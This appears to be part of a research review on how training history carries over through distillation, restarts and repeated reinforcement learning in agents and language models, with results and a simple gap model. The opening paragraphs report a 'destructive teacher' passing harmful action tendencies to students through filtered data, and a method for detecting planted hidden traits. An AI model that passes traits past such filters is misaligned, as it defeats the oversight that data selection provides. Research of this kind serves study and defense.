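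In a second test, the agents could look around before acting, and their choices were carried out. The control students stayed near the untrained model's rate of 3.2%, while students of the destructive teacher reached 24.9%. A smaller student of the same teacher reached 31.3%, compared with 12.4% for the untrained smaller model. This is stronger evidence of transfer between model sizes than the first test provided, although Dang and colleagues did not run the controls with the smaller model.

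They could not establish how the habit was passed on, but the filtering may have contributed, which matters for any method that selects distillation data. The filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans and almost none of the control teachers'. The remaining tasks were therefore not a random sample, and the selection as a whole could reflect the teacher's bias even if each remaining plan was harmless. Similarly, in policy distillation, the states can reveal the teacher's preferred route even with every action removed.

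Recorded experience can also carry useful history from one network to another. *ROSS* (2026) reused successful recordings from an earlier reinforcement-learning run to train two versions of a language model, one from before that run and one from after it. The two versions reached similar scores when trained on the same recordings, so what the model had learned in the first run could largely be recovered from the run's data, without its weights.

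Most of these tests look for a trait that the researchers planted, but with an ordinary agent, nobody knows in advance which effects of history to test for. Egan and colleagues propose a way to search for unknown traits. They train copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher and look for a change in the weights that is nearly the same in every copy, assuming that skills vary with the dataset but the trait does not. Exaggerating that change revealed the planted animal preferences, and removing it suppressed them with little effect on performance. The method always returns some direction in weight space, even if no trait exists. It also relies on the teacher and students sharing a base model, so using it on students with fresh weights would need a new justification.

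### What repetition adds

Even if one round of distillation removes part of the difference between two training histories, many rounds may not remove all of it. The simple model below shows when some of the difference remains. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

Let $g_n$ be the gap between two groups of agents with different histories after $n$ rounds, such as the difference in how often they choose object A. Each round of distillation keeps a share $r$ of the gap, and the reinforcement learning that follows adds an amount $d$:

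$$g_{n+1} = r\,g_n + d, \qquad g_n = r^n g_0 + d\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If $r$ is below 1, the contribution of the original gap $g_0$ shrinks toward zero, but the total gap tends to $d/(1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, $d = 0.1$ and $g_0 = 0.45$, it tends to 0.2.

| Round | Gap after distillation | Gap after further reinforcement learning | Gap if reinforcement learning added nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.45 | 0.45 |
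| 1 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Limit | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |

The model assumes that $r$ and $d$ are the same in every round, that one number describes the gap adequately, and that each new phase of reinforcement learning pushes the groups apart in the same direction. The last assumption is the most doubtful because both groups now train on the same task. If the new differences are random instead, the average gap tends to zero, but individual pairs of groups still differ. If the random additions have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the gap approaches $0.1/\sqrt{1-0.5^2} \approx 0.12$.

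A systematic push is most likely where the policy's own choices reinforce it, as with a preferred route in the maze. The amount that reinforcement learning adds to the gap then depends on how large the gap already is. If distillation keeps a fraction $r$ of the gap and reinforcement learning multiplies it by $1+a$, each round multiplies the gap by $r(1+a)$. Reinforcement learning has to double the gap to cancel the effect of distillation that halves it, but growth of about 11% is enough if distillation keeps 90% of the gap, as it might for a choice between equally good routes.

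The value of $r$ probably differs between the three places where training history can remain. It should be close to 1 for actions that the student copies directly, and it could be near 0 for features that no longer affect the teacher's outputs, as in the image and unlearning experiments. For unseen states, it depends on how much the training outputs reveal. Nobody has measured $r$ for a reinforcement-learning agent in any of these places, and the invented before-and-after example shows that three students per history would be too few to determine it.

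In practice, agents also go through few rounds of distillation. The ProcGen agents changed networks only twice, so with $r = 0.5$ a quarter of the original gap would remain even if reinforcement learning added nothing to it. Ending training with distillation would halve the remaining gap, because in the table's limit the gap is 0.10 just after a student has copied its teacher and 0.20 after further reinforcement learning.

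## Language models, which restart from pretrained weights

In pretraining, a language model starts with random weights and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers to instructions, and finally reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that earn reward. The state is the text so far, and the policy is the network's probability for each possible next token.

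Repeating pretraining for every new student would be extremely expensive. Even OLMo 2 1B, a small public model with a billion weights, was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Researchers therefore usually restart from a pretrained checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before reinforcement learning. Restarting this way discards only the weight changes made after the checkpoint.

The teacher's training after pretraining can affect the student only through the distillation data, by the data-processing argument from the previous section. The influence of pretraining has no such limit, because the student starts from the pretrained weights. The teacher and student also share initial weights, the condition that most favours hidden transfer. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), a student gained 5.3 percentage points on a coding test from a teacher's one-word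 answers to unrelated prompts.

### Branches that differ only in their last pretraining data

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested whether pretraining history can matter when two models look alike. They made six branches from an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint that had trained on 49 billion tokens. Each branch trained on another 500 million tokens, about 1% more, from a different source. One source was educational web text, and another was safety text, which contained harmful requests, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts. All six branches then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests.

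After fine-tuning, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. The two branches also scored within about a point of each other on general capability and instruction following. Further training unrelated to safety then lowered both refusal rates, but the web branch's fell much more.

| Further training | Refusal lost, web branch | Refusal lost, safety branch |
|---|---|---|
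| Preferences between pairs of answers | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning, greatest common divisors | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Reinforcement learning, number puzzles | 18.2 points | 10.5 points |

The two branches learned the arithmetic about equally well. On greatest common divisors, for example, they reached 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, so the safety branch did not keep its refusals by learning less arithmetic.

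In a further comparison, two branches trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. Training on answer preferences then reduced refusal by an average of 20.9 points when the safety text had come last and 35.9 points when it had come first. This is path dependence in the narrow sense. But training on web text after the safety text largely removed the protection, whereas the maze agents trained in two stages kept their early preferences.

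The effect also shrank as the model's earlier training grew. The same 500 million tokens of safety text protected 9.1 points of refusal at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, 3.0 points at 504 billion (with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds) and about 0.5 points at 4 trillion. Cutting the safety text to 5 million tokens at the earliest checkpoint also nearly eliminated the effect, so the safety text's share of training seems to matter more than the amount of earlier training. That share was about 1% at the earliest checkpoint. The same share of a 4-trillion-token run would be 40 billion tokens, which Lu and colleagues did not test.

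The six branches' refusal rates were not perfectly matched after fine-tuning (analysis of variance gave $F = 3.3$, just above the 5% threshold of about 3.1 for six groups of three seeds). This does not undermine the main comparison, because the safety branch started slightly behind. A more serious weakness is that the seeds varied only the stages after pretraining, so chance differences within a single pretraining run could have contributed to the effect. The same comparison on another model, Pythia 1B, gave losses of 25.3 and 10.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

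The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, and the two branches' outputs differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as measured by a separate classifier. The data used at the end of pretraining therefore preserved a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgement about when to refuse.

To remove this difference, the two branches would have to restart from the 49-billion-token checkpoint they share, or from an earlier one. Restarting from the fine-tuned checkpoints would not remove it, because their weights already contain it.

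### Earlier rewards and earlier fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning can also change how fast a model learns later. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on a game with two button presses. One copy earned a reward with probability 0.9 for pressing B then A, and with probability 0.1 for any other sequence. Its partner received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it pressed. After 64 updates, Schulz reset the optimiser and trained both copies on a version of the game with new button names, with each of the four possible sequences as the target in a separate run.

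The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers improved by 4.02 points more than their partners, whose rewards had not (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16, where 100 points is a reward of 1). They improved more in all eight pairs. Both kinds of copy performed about equally well after 16 updates, so the earlier rewards affected how fast the copies learned but not the performance they reached. In a follow-up from eight other starting checkpoints, copies with no reward training learned about as fast as the partners. The difference therefore came mostly from the benefit of rewards that depended on the answers, not from harm done by rewards that did not.

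However, the two copies had practised different answers. Copies of the first kind pressed B and then A in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, while their partners did so in 634. A second experiment removed this difference by training both copies on the same prewritten answers, with two rewards for every eight plays. One copy's rewards always followed B and then A, while the other's fell on random plays. On a new three-step task, the first copy's probability of a correct answer rose by 8.67 points more than the other's (7.71 to 9.45), and it rose more in all 16 pairs.

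These were toy games, and Schulz trained only parts of the last four of the model's 28 layers. All the copies had also already learned the rewarded sequence before the experiment. Schulz does not rule out that any training that pushes the answers consistently in one direction would give the same benefit. The first result also held in a model about three times as large, with an advantage of 3.90 points over four starting checkpoints. Going back to a checkpoint from before the reward training would discard this advantage along with any damage.

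Supervised fine-tuning can have the opposite effect. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes through the data. The two versions answered 15.2% and 15.8% of test problems correctly, but the one with more fine-tuning gained less from later reinforcement learning. To remedy this, they averaged the more heavily fine-tuned model's weights with those of the pretrained model, then reset the neurons most responsible for its overconfidence to their pretrained values. The averaging resembles shrink and perturb, with pretrained weights in place of random ones. Together, the two steps improved later reinforcement learning, but they move the model back towards its pretrained state, so they cannot remove the influence of pretraining.

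### On-policy distillation

ITER's students learn from states that their teachers visited. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher gives its next-token probabilities at each point in them. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, define the loss as

$$L_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_S(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

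where $x$ is the question, $y$ the student's answer and $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer before token $t$. The most common version estimates each term from the token the student actually chose. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the estimate is $\log(0.5/0.05) \approx 2.3$, and training makes the token less likely.

On-policy distillation suits a pretrained student, whose first attempts are already readable. A network with random weights would write random tokens, and the teacher's probabilities for continuing them would contain little information about how to answer the question. The developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 have all used the method.

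The teacher can also be an older version of the student. When Li, Zuo and colleagues distilled a model trained by reinforcement learning from its own earlier checkpoint, its scores fell almost exactly to their level before reinforcement learning. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) used an earlier checkpoint to restore most of a model's lost performance. A second round of reinforcement learning had cut the model's score on a question-answering benchmark in Indian languages from 50.4 to 17.7, and distillation from the first-round checkpoint raised it to 47.1.

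Both students kept their current weights, so neither experiment rules out lasting traces of the later training. In the English and Korean unlearning experiment described earlier, a student that kept its old weights quickly relearned a skill that had disappeared from its outputs. Restarting from the earlier checkpoint would discard the later weights as well.

### RLoop

*RLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a procedure that repeatedly discards the weights produced by reinforcement learning but keeps some of the answers found during training. Each round begins with 200 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The procedure then collects correct answers to hard problems, which the model solved less than 10% of the time. It goes back to the policy from the start of the round, fine-tunes it on those answers and uses the result to start the next round. The restarted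 policy learns only from the chosen answers, not from the probabilities of the policy that generated them.

The paper is inconsistent about which model training restarts from. Its algorithm returns to the model from the start of the current round, but its discussion of stability describes a return to the original base model. If the algorithm is right, the weights accumulate changes from every round of fine-tuning. If training instead returns to the base model each round, earlier rounds can influence the weights only through the answers they help produce.

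Zeng and colleagues compared three rounds of RLoop with 600 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Answers correct | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.8% | 47.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 31.5% | 48.3% |
| RLoop | 34.4% | 55.7% |

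AIME 2024, one of the four benchmarks, was also used to choose which checkpoints to evaluate. Excluding it reduces RLoop's advantage from 2.9 to 1.6 points in accuracy and from 7.4 to 6.6 points in problems solved at least once. RLoop still helped the model find a wider range of solutions, but it improved accuracy only slightly.

They also measured forgetting, the share of problems that an earlier checkpoint could solve and a later one could not. In ordinary reinforcement learning it reached 35%, which is about ten problems, since the validation set had only 30. RLoop forgot less from one round to the next, but about as much within each round.

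Forgetting is different from dependence on training history, because a model could keep every skill it learned and still depend heavily on the order in which it learned them. Zeng and colleagues did not run RLoop after different training histories, so they did not measure that dependence.

### Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation

*Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used distillation for the restart itself. In the first stage, a frozen copy of the model is given a reference solution to each problem and teaches another copy that is not given it. After 100 steps, the improved copy becomes the teacher for the second stage. There it spends another 100 steps training a student reset to the original weights, and neither is given the solutions. The procedure involves no reinforcement learning.

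With a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three mathematics competitions rose from 18.1% to 19.6% after the first stage, and the reset student reached 24.0%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 18.7% to 20.2%, and the reset student reached 22.0%. Continuing the first stage to 200 steps lowered accuracy to 9.1% for the smaller model and 13.9% for the larger one. These results are with the models' extended reasoning switched off. With it on, the gains over the original models were only 1.4 and 1.9 points, respectively.

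The reset alone does not explain the improvement. When the teacher in the second stage saw the reference solutions again, the smaller student reached only 12.2%, although it had restarted from the same original weights. Wu and colleagues suggest that a student without the solution cannot easily follow a teacher that has it.

Repeating the distillation, with the improved 4-billion-parameter student as the teacher of another reset copy, lowered accuracy from 23.1% to 19.4%, a difference of 20 correct answers out of 540. This shows that a better teacher does not always produce a better student, but it does not prove that repetition is harmful, because the new student may have needed more than 100 steps to copy its teacher.

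Wu and colleagues measured performance and how well the model kept its other abilities. On a broad test of knowledge, for instance, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 3.5 points after the first stage alone and 1.9 after both stages. But every student had the same pretraining history as its teacher, and the study did not compare teachers with different histories.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Train Ahead, Distill Back*, also trained a model further and then used it to teach a student reset to the original weights. The teacher first wrote its own solution to each problem and was given that solution while teaching. When the solution was wrong, the original model taught instead. A 4-billion-parameter student reached 41.3%, compared with 27.5% for ordinary self-distillation. Direct distillation from the improved model, without a solution provided, gave 24.7%. The large gain therefore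 depended on giving the teacher a solution as well as on the restart.

### Reinforcement learning distilled back into its starting point

The closest language-model equivalent of one round of ITER is an experiment in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026). Ma trained a 9-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on programming problems, then used it to teach a copy of the starting model. On 172 new problems, the starting model scored 7.10 out of 100 and the teacher 14.65. After ten updates, the students averaged 13.55 over three seeds, recovering 85% of the teacher's gain. In a similar experiment on mathematics with a much smaller model, students recovered 82%.

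The programming student's weights mostly changed in different directions from its teacher's. Only 0.39% of the student's change lay along the 64 main directions of the teacher's change, though this was about 19 times the share expected by chance. The student could therefore reproduce most of the teacher's performance without reproducing most of its change in weights, but it did not improve on the teacher. Distillation took about 57 GPU-hours, but it required an already trained teacher, whose training took an estimated 1,243 GPU-hours.

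Whether the restart worked also depended on the student's own history, even when average scores were similar. Ma fine-tuned another copy of the starting model on solutions written by a different, stronger model. This barely changed the copy's average score, from 7.10 to 6.88. Training it with the same teacher and ten-update recipe then lowered its average score by 1.28 points, which is within the margin of error, and its average best score in five attempts by 8.78 points. The comparison used only one run, and the two students were not fully matched because the fine-tuned one started with a higher best score.

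Ma measured performance and similarity to the teacher, but not whether restarting makes teachers with different histories more similar. A restarted student may also lose useful facts. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reports the result in its title for teachers that share their students' initial weights. If this holds more widely, a restarted student could regain a teacher's problem-solving skills but not the facts the teacher learned after the checkpoint.

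### Starting from random weights

No 2026 study seems to have distilled a language model trained by reinforcement learning into a network with random weights. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distils a policy trained on recorded data into a reinitialised, partly frozen network before training on new experience, but the policy is not a language model. The unlearning experiments distilled language models into randomly initialised networks, but to remove skills rather than the effects of reinforcement learning.

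Those experiments used models with 100 million parameters, small enough to make a direct test practical. Researchers could take two such models with different pretraining histories, give them the same reinforcement learning, and distil each into both its own pretrained checkpoint and a network with random weights. All four students would then go through the same further training. If the students that started from random weights responded more alike than those that restarted from the checkpoints, the pretrained weights would be preserving part of the difference between the two models. The random-weight students would need ordinary text as well as their teachers' answers to learn language, and both would have to receive the same text to avoid adding a new difference in history.
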